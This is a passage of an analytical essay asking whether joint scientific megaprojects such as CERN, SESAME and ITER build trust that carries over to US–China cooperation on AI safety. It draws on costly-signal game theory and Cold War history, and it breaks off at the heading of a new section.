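# Can joint scientific megaprojects build trust for cooperation on AI safety?

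## The claim that joint science builds trust, and how to test it

A scientific megaproject is a project so large that several states fund and run it together. The best known are CERN, the particle-physics laboratory outside Geneva, the International Space Station, and ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Scientists from states that treat each other as military or strategic rivals have worked together on all three. Since the mid-twentieth century, some diplomats and scientists have hoped that states that build something useful together will come to trust each other, and then find it easier to manage the dangers they pose to one another.

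In recent years, the hope that joint science builds trust has extended to artificial intelligence. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, comes mainly from companies in the United States and China, two rivals that could each suffer from the other's mistakes. One proposal is a joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI", where several states would build or study advanced AI together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a possible meeting ground for adversaries. Countries could build trust by raising their investments step by step, "tit for tat", and the more each country invested, the less likely it would be to be hiding a project of similar size. The paper adds that this depends on incentives already being aligned well enough for the process to start.

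The claim links two kinds of cooperation. A shared-benefit project is joint work toward something all the partners want, such as knowledge, energy or health. Risk cooperation is joint action to limit a danger. Carry-over is any effect of a shared-benefit project that makes risk cooperation between the same states more likely or more durable.

### What risk cooperation on AI would involve

Cooperation on AI risk could mean incident warnings, common tests, verification or agreed limits. These differ greatly in how much they require a government to expose, and warnings require the least. If an AI system in one country malfunctions and damages computers in another, the victim may mistake the damage for a deliberate attack, and a telephone call can prevent that. Diplomats class a hotline for such calls as a confidence-building measure, a modest step meant to reduce fear and misreading.

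Common tests require more, because both sides would have to agree on how to measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, say, or break into a power grid. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) argues that the two countries should work together on how models behave, how to stress-test them and how to analyse incidents, and that they can do so without shared rules or harmonised laws. The difficulty is that a good test for a dangerous ability also lets its user measure how close a model is to having it.

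Verification means checking, by technical means or inspection, that another party does what it has promised. Sastry and colleagues think computing hardware gives inspectors something they can check, because training a frontier model can take thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. But the same data centre holds commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* lists verification problems and a lack of strategic trust among the things that already complicate dialogue between the two governments. Agreed limits, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, are harder still, because a state that keeps to a limit while its rival breaks it may fall behind in a technology that decides the balance of power. A case in which joint science led to a hotline would therefore be weak evidence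 that it can lead to limits.

### Three routes from the laboratory to the treaty

Trust might carry over from joint science through the scientists themselves. Those who spend years working on the same instrument learn which colleagues they can trust, and some of them go on to advise governments. MacCarthy and Schonander made a version of this argument for AI in a July 2026 Brookings Institution paper. According to the summary in Observatorio Global's *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, they expect that including scientists and engineers in bilateral talks will increase trust between the two sides.

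The political scientist Peter Haas described the mechanism in 1992. An epistemic community, as he called it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes and values and want the same policy. Such a network can sway a government when an issue is technical and uncertain, because officials then need someone to explain what causes what, and sometimes where their own interests lie. *The Effectiveness of Science Diplomacy between Adversarial States* (Rüland, 2023) applied the idea to a marine-conservation partnership between Americans and Cubans that lasted more than ten years despite very bad relations between the two countries. Rüland concluded that scientific cooperation can ease tension between adversaries if a close-knit epistemic community promotes it.

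The result may not apply to AI. Expert networks are thought to have the most influence in "low politics", meaning fields like environmental protection where the stakes are small enough for ministers to leave matters to specialists. Frontier AI is already a question of national security, and Rüland points out that suspicion between rivals can quickly turn even an ordinary research project into one.

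Institutions might sustain trust where individuals cannot. A megaproject obliges governments to pay dues and deliver parts for decades, through changes of leadership, and every partner can see who does so. *Bold Ambition*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences study of large international projects, argues that keeping commitments matters both for the project itself and for the belief that the United States "will remain a reliable scientific partner". This claim covers only scientific reliability, and a government could pay its share of an accelerator on time for thirty years and still cheat on a weapons treaty.

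In *Building Trust*, Hoffman argues instead that trusting relationships between rivals emerge from agreements that guarantee each government a voice in joint decisions and protect it from what it fears most, domination from outside and political competition at home. If that is right, a megaproject could help by providing a model for a safety body's council and voting rules, whether or not the scientists liked each other.

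Bargaining does not require goodwill. When one government badly wants a share in a project, its partners can ask for a safety commitment in return and threaten to exclude it later if it breaks its word. Sastry and colleagues suggest something similar, that members of a joint AI laboratory could withhold investment if they had concerns about its safety or security. But once the issues are linked, governments can also use the project as leverage in a quarrel over trade or territory, which puts the safety arrangement at risk too.

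### Functionalism, spillover and the critics

The thinking behind these routes is older than most of the megaprojects. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist who worked in Britain, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943. He distrusted grand constitutions for world government. He wanted states to begin with particular tasks, such as shipping, railways or disease control, and to set up an international body for each. He expected that as people came to depend on these bodies, they would become loyal to them, and frontiers would matter less. Political scientists call this theory functionalism.

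Ernst Haas, Peter's father, described a mechanism one could look for in the record. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had pooled control of both industries. Joint control of one sector created pressure to integrate related sectors. For instance, the price of coal depends on what railways charge to move it. Firms and trade unions that had learned to get results from the joint authority also wanted it to do more. Haas called this spillover.

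Advocates of megaprojects rely on spillover, often without using the word, but Haas's own case, the European Coal and Steel Community, should worry them. Its six members were on the same side in the Cold War, and France and Germany, though recent enemies, were no longer military rivals by the 1950s. Cooperation also began with the danger and moved on to shared benefits. Coal and steel were the raw materials of war, and the French government proposed pooling them in 1950 to make another war with Germany materially impossible. Advocates hope for the reverse with AI, that sharing the benefits of science will lead to cooperation on safety. Haas himself lost confidence in the idea, and in 1975 he wrote of the obsolescence of regional integration theory.

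The present-day argument is called science diplomacy. In 2010 the Royal Society in London and the American Association for the Advancement of Science distinguished several senses of the term. The relevant one here is "science for diplomacy", the use of scientific cooperation to improve relations between countries. According to Rüland, its advocates hold that universal values of science such as rationality and transparency create a setting free of ideology, and that this works even where political or religious tension is high. The meeting behind the 2010 document also had the less publicised aim of exploring how science could reduce tension between Western and Muslim-majority countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the wars that followed.

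Critics find the evidence thin. Rüland searched for lasting collaborations between hostile states that had helped restore communication between them, and found only a few. One of the best-known candidates is SESAME, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays) in Jordan, whose members include Israel and Iran. The sociologist Charlotte Rungius studied it and attributed its reputation for bringing rivals together to favourable press coverage. The standard of success is also low in much of this literature, where a project counts as effective if it reopens a channel of communication, even if the two sides agree on nothing. Rüland chose the Cuban partnership because it looked like a success by that standard, so the case can show how a project reopens communication but not how often projects do so.

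Critics also dispute the order of events, arguing that governments first decide to improve relations and then permit or pay for joint science as a symbol of the change. *Science diplomacy and the improvement of the world order*, a paper for a historians' conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, draws on existing literature about six cases, including the Soviet-American polio vaccine trials, the Apollo–Soyuz space flight and "volcano diplomacy" with North Korea. It provisionally finds that international politics influences scientific cooperation much more than the other way round, although an open channel between opposing countries has some diplomatic use. LSE's *War in Ukraine highlights the enduring myths of science diplomacy* (2022) gives a similar account of east-central Europe after the Cold War, where research funding was part of a much larger political and economic project of European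 integration.

Robinson (2019), in *Science Mega-Project Communities*, drew on more than seventy interviews about CERN, ITER and the space station. He regards all three as remarkably effective, but advises anyone who wants to launch another megaproject to be ready when a major power's core interests shift.

Trust built in a joint project may still carry over to other areas. Better relations between rival countries may lead to a joint project, which may then ease the next period of tension. But if better relations led to both a joint space mission and an arms treaty, the mission did not cause the treaty, even if the dates line up well.

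### Trust as an inference

Game theory can help analyze what a state can reasonably conclude from a rival's cooperative act. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) sets out a theory of reassurance through costly signals, which are acts that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. Kydd defines trust as a state's estimate of the probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

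*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a simple version of the model. Two states each choose whether to cooperate. Each is either benign or hostile, and knows its own type but not the other's. Either type gets 0 if neither state cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates and the other cheats. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a cooperative partner. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from cheating. They play two rounds, and after the first, each sees what the other did and updates its belief about the other's type.

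How much the first round reveals depends on the stakes. When the stakes are small and trust is already fairly high, hostile states cooperate too, because they give up little by doing so and can set up a more profitable betrayal later. Cooperation then doesn't show whether a state is benign or hostile. When the stakes are high and trust is low, even benign states hold back. There is a range between these extremes in which a benign state will take the risk and a hostile one will cheat, so cooperation distinguishes them. Kydd later argued that such a range exists however suspicious the two sides are at the start, though more suspicious states must begin with smaller steps.

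A signal is costly in this sense when a cheat would lose more by sending it than an honest state would. A billion-dollar telescope does not qualify, despite its expense, because it costs both of them the same. Opening a weapons plant to inspectors does, because the honest state loses some secrecy while the cheat loses its whole scheme. The proposal from Sastry and colleagues has some force on this test, since a state that commits chips to a joint laboratory cannot use them in a secret race. The force depends on how large a share of its chips the state commits.

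### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose mutual restraint in some branch of AI is worth 1 to a state, being cheated while it holds back costs it 3, and staying out of the deal is worth 0. If it thinks its rival trustworthy with probability *p*, the deal is worth

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.75.

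Let the state start undecided, at 0.5. Its rival now joins a profitable science project. Trustworthy rivals would join 95% of the time and cheats 85% of the time, since the project pays cheats too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

That is not nearly enough. Suppose instead that the rival accepts an intrusive inspection, which 80% of trustworthy rivals and 20% of cheats would accept. The same formula gives 0.80, so the deal goes ahead.

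| What the state offers its rival | Trustworthy rivals who accept | Cheats who accept | Trust after acceptance | Trust after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable science project | 95% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Intrusive inspection | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Refusing the science project, which nearly everyone accepts, lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.25, a much larger change than joining produces. If leaving a project affects trust the way refusing one does, a state could lose far more trust by leaving than it gained by joining.

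Many small projects might together provide enough evidence of trustworthiness. Each one multiplies the odds that the rival is trustworthy by about 1.12, so ten would raise the odds from even to just over three to one, which is the threshold. But this holds only if each project provides independent evidence. If an untrustworthy rival would join all ten for the same reason, that it benefits from them, the tenth adds almost no evidence.

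Initial trust matters too, since even the inspection raises it only to 0.63 if it starts at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Kydd would recommend a series of well-chosen steps, but people may not respond to them as his theory requires. When Yoder and Haynes had subjects play his game in a laboratory, cooperation did work as a signal, and worked best at intermediate stakes, as he predicted. But the effect was far smaller than his model implies, and pairs of benign players still often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, although Kydd had expected it to make no difference in the end. Foreign ministries may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a weak signal to win over a very suspicious audience.

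A deal can also become possible without any increase in trust. If verification would expose a cheat early enough to cut the loss from 3 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.75 to one third, and a state whose trust is 0.5 should sign. Much recent advice to Washington and Beijing takes low trust as given. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls for practical cooperation alongside competition, and *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel". Experts in China Daily (2026) think the two governments can align safety standards for the riskiest models and open emergency channels without first building broad trust. If they are right, advocates of joint science must also show that a lack of trust is the obstacle to cooperation.

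### What the model leaves out

In Kydd's model, a rival is either benign or hostile throughout, and its actions only reveal which. Mitrany and Ernst Haas focused on how ties and habits change what a government wants. Twenty years of shared work might leave a country with officials who know the other side well and companies that depend on the partnership. A state that would once have cheated might then prefer not to, a change that an analysis of signals does not capture.

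Forsberg (1999) argues in *Power, interests and trust* that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust. If so, joint science was at most one source of that trust. American officials who doubted Soviet promises on arms took notice in 1986 when Mikhail Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. That decision concerned how the Soviet Union treated its own citizens rather than scientific cooperation.

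The model also treats each state as a single actor, but scientists in two countries may trust one another completely while their defence ministries do not. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes such a split, in which American and Chinese researchers have intensified their joint work on AI governance while their governments have not coordinated on regulation, standards or enforcement.

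In AI cooperation, each government needs to know whether its partner is competent as well as honest. A government may make a promise sincerely and still lose control of a model that one of its companies has built. Joint technical work could show each side how competent the other is, which is a point in favour of joint science. A model in which states are only benign or hostile does not include this benefit.

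### Four questions for every case

People who worked on a joint project often write its history, and they tend to remember that it brought countries together. Four questions help to tell whether the project built trust that carried over into other areas or whether its participants just remember it fondly.

1. Were the partners rivals at the time? Allies that run a laboratory together had most of their trust beforehand. Former enemies under a common protector, like the members of the Coal and Steel Community, are an in-between case and a poor guide to Washington and Beijing.

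2. Which came first, the science or the thaw? The most persuasive case would be one where risk cooperation followed a project while relations were otherwise flat or getting worse. Where relations had already improved, the project may be one more effect of the improvement.

3. Did the same people or institutions shape the risk agreement? Carry-over ought to leave traces, such as a physicist from the project on the negotiating team, an inspection procedure copied from its rulebook, or a record of one concession traded for another. Without any such trace, the claim rests on timing alone.

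4. Did cooperation hold when it became costly? Cheats keep cheap promises too, so the informative moments are wars, sanctions and budget cuts. It also matters which cooperation held. Partners may keep a space station flying through a war because neither can fly it alone, and that is no evidence of carry-over unless the warnings, inspections or limits between them survived as well.

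## CERN and physicists on both sides of the Iron Curtain

Advocates of joint science usually cite CERN first. Herwig Schopper, a German physicist, ran the laboratory from 1981 to 1988. In *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015), he recalls that it was founded because physicists wanted machines that no European country could afford alone, and politicians wanted countries that had just been at war to work together peacefully. His recollections are the best-known evidence that CERN helped the superpowers reach agreements.

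### A Western laboratory without military secrets

Twelve states signed CERN's convention in 1953, among them France, Britain, Italy and West Germany. None belonged to the Soviet bloc, and the one communist signatory, Yugoslavia, had broken with Moscow five years earlier. CERN's founders, like those of the Coal and Steel Community, therefore included states that had recently fought each other but none that were rivals at the time.

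CERN's convention, quoted in the Helsinki Institute of Physics' *CERN, Finland and International relations*, provides that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. These rules removed most grounds for suspicion in advance, because discoveries about quarks don't give any member a weapon and a laboratory that publishes its findings doesn't need to be inspected. CERN therefore never had to solve the problem of verification, which a "CERN for AI" could hardly avoid.

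The Council governs the laboratory, and each member state has one vote and two seats on it, one for a scientist and one for an administrator. Members pay into a central fund roughly in proportion to their national income. Lucibella explains in *CERN* that this fund pays for the accelerators and other infrastructure, while separate collaborations build and pay for the detectors, so one late partner need not delay the whole laboratory. The historian John Krige told Lucibella that some governments pay their dues from the foreign-policy budget, so CERN doesn't have to compete with domestic science for that money.

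In *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006), Krige also argued that influential Americans promoted Western European science partly for Cold War purposes, with the help of European elites who shared their values. He called this "consensual hegemony". Several Europeans had already proposed a joint laboratory, but the idea gained momentum when the American physicist Isidor Rabi took it up at a UNESCO meeting in 1950. In *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto note, citing Krige's research, that Rabi also endorsed a report on using science to advance American aims, including the containment of communism in Europe. In 1953 the French communist press attacked CERN as a scheme to put European talent at America's service.

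### Dubna and Protvino

CERN's contact with Soviet physicists began in August 1955 at the United Nations' Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva. The Soviet delegation informally proposed joining CERN, which declined, officially because it was admitting no new members for at least two years. That November Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the department that built Soviet nuclear weapons, advised the Communist Party leadership to found an eastern laboratory instead. He was sure that the Americans would use CERN's results, and he warned that socialist countries might pay for its machines and then lose access to them in a crisis.

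Eleven socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, in March 1956. From the start, its planners intended it to exchange data and staff with CERN, but exchanges were limited. Three Dubna physicists came to Geneva for six months in 1960, and two CERN researchers went to Dubna after a further agreement in 1961.

A larger venture followed at Protvino, near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where the Soviet Union was building an accelerator. In 1967 it set a world record, with more than twice the energy of CERN's. Soviet physicists wanted CERN's system for ejecting the beam and its separator for sorting the particles in it. Under an agreement signed in 1967, CERN supplied both, mixed teams built and tested the separator, and CERN's physicists gained access to the Soviet accelerator. One senior Italian adviser at CERN thought the project was more political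 than scientific, but both sides had good professional reasons to want it.

The equipment had to pass Western export controls, which existed partly to stop Soviet engineers from copying such equipment. CERN sorted the components by country of origin and asked each government for permission. European governments agreed, and Swiss officials interpreted their rules generously. The United States blocked a laser, so the staff at Protvino had to find a substitute. CERN packed the crates in June 1968. Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia two months later, but the collaboration continued and completed its first joint experiments by the end of the year.

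Scientific cooperation therefore continued when political relations worsened, but it is much harder to show that it influenced politics. France had signed its own agreement on Protvino in 1966 as part of Charles de Gaulle's opening to Moscow, and CERN followed with an agreement of its own. Before renewing it, CERN's managers waited for the outcome of the Helsinki conference on European security, because they expected it to determine how much scientific contact with the East their governments would allow. They also restricted political activism among the staff to protect relations with governments on both sides. That may have helped to keep the exchanges going, but it made discussions about missiles unlikely to begin at the laboratory.

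The United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe never built an accelerator together. In September 1971, 45 of their physicists met near Geneva to discuss a "world accelerator". Three years later Robert Wilson, director of the American laboratory now called Fermilab, proposed merging his laboratory with CERN and the Soviet laboratory at Protvino under a "super-council". The physicists could not persuade their governments to put a shared machine ahead of national advantage. Instead, East and West got access to each other's machines through agreements that either side could let lapse.

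### A contract and a dinner

Schopper believed these exchanges had helped the superpowers deal with each other. He wrote in 2015 that CERN's contract with Protvino became the model for one between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that this second contract "created sufficient trust" for an agreement signed by Presidents Ford and Brezhnev.

Hof and colleagues found in the archives that in 1967 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, sent Moscow a proposal whose wording resembled CERN's agreement. Talks stalled, but six Americans spent half a year at Protvino in 1970. On 30 November 1970 the two governments agreed on joint research there and at the new American accelerator in Illinois, and each side was to send seven scientists to the other. The motives were competitive. American officials feared losing their lead in physics to Europe, and the Soviets wanted access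 to the Illinois machine. Unlike CERN, the Americans insisted on strict reciprocity in people and equipment, which had already slowed their exchanges with the Soviets for a decade.

The second part of Schopper's account fits the record less well. Richard Nixon, not Gerald Ford, reached the 1973 accord with Brezhnev that provided for joint use of accelerators. Ford became president only in August 1974. Perhaps Schopper had in mind the statement on strategic arms that Ford and Brezhnev issued at Vladivostok that November. The names would then be right, but the connection with physics would be harder to see, since the strategic arms talks began in 1969, before the accelerator agreement of 1970. By then the superpowers already had a hotline and a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, both from 1963. Hof and colleagues describe the 1973 accord as a shared agenda covering disarmament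 and accelerators, which suggests that a thaw in relations produced both, rather than that physics produced disarmament.

Schopper's other story bears more directly on risk cooperation. He wrote that in 1985, officials preparing the meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached a deadlock. By his account, a physicist in the American delegation asked whether CERN could host a private discussion, and an invitation to dinner there resolved the problem. Schopper (2022), *Science for peace?*, gives a slightly different version, in which the impasse is in the disarmament negotiations themselves and "one of the negotiators" asks him to invite the key experts. He offered the dinner as proof that trust built in science can influence politics.

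The setting is plausible. The Soviets had walked out of arms talks in Geneva in 1983, and Reagan and Gorbachev met in the city on 19–21 November 1985, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva remembers turning point in Cold War*. Schopper, then director-general, could have issued the invitation. But neither version includes a guest's name, the date of the dinner or the issue that had stalled the talks. At the summit the two sides agreed to speed up work towards a 50% cut in nuclear weapons. Their dispute over Reagan's planned missile defences continued long afterwards, so the dinner cannot have settled it.

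Schopper and Gillies (2024) say in *Herwig Schopper*, a biography based on long interviews, that much of what matters in science diplomacy happens off the record, and that many of Schopper's stories took considerable detective work to verify. They do not claim absolute historical certainty for their account. Schopper died in August 2025, aged 101. His papers fill 31 metres of shelving, according to CERN's *Archives of Herwig F. Schopper*, and a historian might still find a guest list among them.

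Schopper's memory of hosting the dinner is fair evidence that it took place and that an American delegate thought CERN a good place to hold it. It is much weaker evidence of what the dinner achieved, because he was not one of the negotiators. Even if he was right about the result, the story mainly shows the value of neutral ground and a discreet host. Nothing in it suggests that the two delegations had learned to trust each other by doing physics together. The only sign that scientific ties carried over into the negotiations is that an American physicist thought of asking CERN, and neither account names him.

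### The break with Russia

On 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the CERN Council held an emergency meeting. Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016. The Council promised to support Ukrainian physicists and observe international sanctions, and CERN's leadership expressed support for Russian scientists who had protested against the war. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that CERN barred its scientists from Dubna's councils and committees later that month.

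In December 2023 the CERN Council decided to end its cooperation agreement with Russia, effective 30 November 2024. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, several hundred of them from Dubna. Swissinfo put the number affected by the break at more than 400. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that a CERN spokesman estimated around 90 Russians had moved to other laboratories and could carry on.

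The institute at Dubna is in Russia, but it kept its link with CERN although the Russian state lost its own, in large part because Dubna's founders had given it a separate legal identity. It is an international organisation with its own CERN agreement, which the CERN Council decided in June 2024 to keep. *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council paper on Russia, called for a two-thirds majority of all member states, while CERN's parallel paper on Dubna required only a simple majority of those voting. In mid-2026, *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, CERN's guidance for Dubna's scientists, still listed both the agreement and the restrictions of March 2022 as in force. Dubna has also found partners elsewhere, and in February 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with KEK, Japan's accelerator laboratory, according to JINR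 (2026).

Science4Peace, a group of physicists, opposed CERN's break with Russia and Belarus. In *A Science4Peace initiative*, Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Russian and Belarusian institutes had helped build CERN's detectors, and that their scientists were about to lose access to data and equipment they partly owned. One detector contains brass from melted-down Russian navy shells. They asked why countries in Asia, Africa or South America should commit money and people to a laboratory that might later exclude them, and added that other projects, including ITER, had found ways to continue. They wanted CERN to preserve access through institutions such as Dubna and to treat all authors alike, by listing either every affiliation or none. A year later, in *Science4Peace* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2025), the group argued for a general rule that no project should exclude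 scientists for their nationality or institution if they agree to do only peaceful civilian research.

The question about future partners is serious. Vannikov worried about the same thing in 1955, and his successors can now say he was right. The question also fits the worked example in the previous section, where refusing a science project reduced trust far more than joining one increased it.

CERN replies that it cut ties with a state and its institutes, and that Russians employed elsewhere remain welcome. Science4Peace thinks this still punishes physicists for their governments' decisions. But institutional partnerships were never as separate from politics as the group would like. Ali and colleagues themselves mention pro-war statements by the heads of some Russian organisations. T-invariant interviewed Andrei Seryakov, a physicist who had worked at CERN for ten years and lost his post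 at St Petersburg State University in 2024 because he opposed the war. A formal partnership with such a university lends standing to the people who removed him. Some critics think the Council was too lenient because it kept the link with Dubna.

Events in 2023 count against the idea that trust built through scientific cooperation carries over to arms control. That February, after more than sixty years of scientific exchanges with CERN, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Hundreds of scientists from Russian institutes were still working with CERN at the time, and they continued to do so for more than a year.

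### SESAME

SESAME, the synchrotron in Jordan, is a harder test than CERN because its members include Israel and Iran, which are open enemies, as well as the Palestinian Authority. Its founders, including Schopper, modelled its statutes and council on CERN's. The laboratory opened in 2017, and Schopper wrote in 2022 that delegates from these governments sat peacefully around one table.

In 2010 assassins in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists connected with SESAME, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari. Iran blamed Israel but stayed in the project. In April 2025 Ali and colleagues still counted SESAME among the bridges across political divides. Two months later, Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists during a twelve-day war with Iran.

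Until that war, the two governments had no publicly known hotline, inspection scheme or arms limit. Their shared membership of SESAME had survived assassinations and sanctions, but it had not led to any visible cooperation on the dangers each country posed to the other. SESAME's defenders can fairly say that a light source for chemists and archaeologists was never likely to influence defence policy. But the low stakes are probably also why two hostile governments were willing to share it.

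## ITER and fusion research between East and West

Fusion research began as part of the race for the hydrogen bomb, whereas CERN's founders excluded military work from the start. Fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun. Both superpowers first wanted fusion reactors to make material for weapons, as the Soviet physicist Vitaly Shafranov recalls in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001). Secret reports at his institute in Moscow used "goo" for plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion happens, and "altitude" for its temperature. A prominent theorist there lost his job in 1952 because he knew someone who had once emigrated.

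### How the secrecy ended

In April 1956 Nikita Khrushchev travelled to Britain with Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme. Kurchatov lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the centre of British nuclear research, and described Soviet fusion experiments in detail. ITER's *60 years ago* notes that the lecture contained no revelations, because British and American scientists had secretly been doing much the same work. Kurchatov did not explicitly ask anyone to collaborate. Some American officials suspected a trick to draw secrets out of naive physicists. Hansard (1956) records that a minister told Parliament the lecture did "not necessitate any special acceleration" of declassification.

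The three governments opened their fusion research in 1958, in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva that September. By then they had less to lose from openness. Kurchatov had begun to push for it when his machines were stuck at temperatures far too low for fusion, and nobody else was close to a working reactor. The governments also kept the most sensitive research secret. Hof (2025) explains in *Fusion divided* that they declassified only magnetic confinement, in which magnetic fields hold the plasma in place. Research on igniting fuel with lasers or particle beams remained classified because the physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb.

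The historian Anna Åberg argues in *The ways and means of ITER* (2021) that fusion suited diplomacy because it was prestigious but far from producing usable results. Frontier AI is also prestigious, but people can already use its results.

### A British laser in Moscow

In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, announced at a conference near Novosibirsk that the T-3 machine had heated the electrons in its plasma to more than ten million degrees and held them there for 10 to 20 milliseconds. T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber with a strong magnetic field and an electric current running through the plasma. Princeton's rival machine had never exceeded one million degrees or one millisecond.

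ITER's *August 1968* describes a heated argument between Artsimovich and Princeton's director, Mel Gottlieb, who told him that the result was impossible and that he must have measured "runaway" electrons. These few electrons break away from the rest and reach very high speeds, and they can carry so much energy that an indirect measurement makes a fairly cool plasma look hot. British physicists also had reason to be careful, because in January 1958 they had announced a record temperature in their own machine, ZETA, and then had to retract it.

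Artsimovich invited the British to come and measure T-3 themselves. Culham, the British fusion laboratory, had spent five years developing a technique that could answer Gottlieb's objection. A laser sends a pulse of light of a single wavelength through the plasma, and the electrons scatter a little of it. Their motion shifts the wavelength of the scattered light, so hotter plasma produces a wider spread of wavelengths. The spread grows with the square root of the temperature, so it is about three times as wide at ten million degrees as at one million. A few runaway electrons hardly affect the measurement, because ordinary electrons scatter nearly all of the light.

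In the spring of 1969, five men from Culham took five tonnes of their own equipment to Moscow. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* describes how they opened the T3 tokamak to fit windows for the laser and struggled with technical problems while their hosts grew impatient. By early August they had measured 88 plasma shots, and most of the temperatures were around ten million degrees. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), published in Nature that November, reported that their figures agreed with those from other techniques wherever the two could be compared directly.

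The British measured the temperature with their own instrument and operated it themselves, so they did not have to rely on anyone else's measurements. Their method would have exposed the specific error their colleagues suspected. Other laboratories could then repeat the experiment. Princeton converted its machine into a tokamak and matched the Soviet results within six months.

The invitation was also a costly signal in Kydd's sense, since a laboratory that doubted its own figures would have risked humiliation by sending it. The visit took place at the Kurchatov Institute, the home of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, so it shows that a host can admit foreign specialists to a sensitive site and still control what they see.

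But Artsimovich wanted the visitors to find what they were looking for. An arms inspector has the harder job of looking for things the host may want to hide, and successful measurements in one building can't prove that there is no missile in another. The strategic arms agreements that the superpowers signed in 1972 relied on satellites to catch cheating and included no visits. There is no sign that the T-3 measurement, which led Western physicists to trust Soviet plasma data, made their governments trust Soviet promises about weapons.

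### From the Geneva summit to the 2006 agreement

Political relations repeatedly determined how far fusion cooperation could go. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to expand it in 1973, during détente. In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed designing a large tokamak with the United States, Europe and Japan, and the four held workshops on it under the name INTOR. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, relations worsened and the Western powers discussed their next steps in fusion without the Soviet Union.

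Evgeny Velikhov, who had led the Soviet fusion programme since 1973, saw another chance when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The two had known each other since their student days. Velikhov told Petrov (*Evgeny Velikhov*, 2015) that he suggested a joint fusion project for Gorbachev's first trip to Paris that autumn. He had tried the idea on an American colleague, Michael Roberts, in Vienna, and Roberts was sure nothing would come of it.

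ITER nearly didn't go ahead. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, and Richard Perle, one of his senior officials, opposed the plan. ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna* quotes Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, who remembered "shouting matches" in the White House Situation Room with officials who thought the project would give away the secrets of Reagan's planned missile defences. Reagan backed it anyway. In *Michael Roberts* (Degitz, 2015), Roberts said he had heard that Reagan did so because he liked the thought of American and Soviet engineers living and working together.

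Reagan and Gorbachev listed fusion last among the 13 points of the statement they issued in Geneva on 21 November 1985. After the two leaders met in Reykjavik in October 1986, Europe and Japan joined the planning, and in March 1987 the four partners named the project ITER. They began design work in 1988.

Each partner wanted an equal share of the work and the prestige. Three offered to host the central design team and none would withdraw, so the partners split the team between Germany, Japan and the United States, and made Moscow the formal seat of the council. The machine grew as designers tried to accommodate every partner. Meanwhile, Congress was losing interest in fusion. Issues in Science and Technology's *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* put the annual American fusion budget at $232 million, down from a peak of about $600 million in the late 1970s. The United States left in 1998,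 which Åberg attributes mainly to domestic finances and politics. By then the Cold War, which had given the project its political purpose, was over.

The remaining partners halved the cost by making the machine smaller and giving up the goal of a plasma that sustains itself indefinitely. The United States returned in 2003, when China and South Korea also joined, and India followed in 2005. France and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and according to ITER, the members negotiated for 18 months before choosing the French site. All seven members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006.

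### Paying in parts

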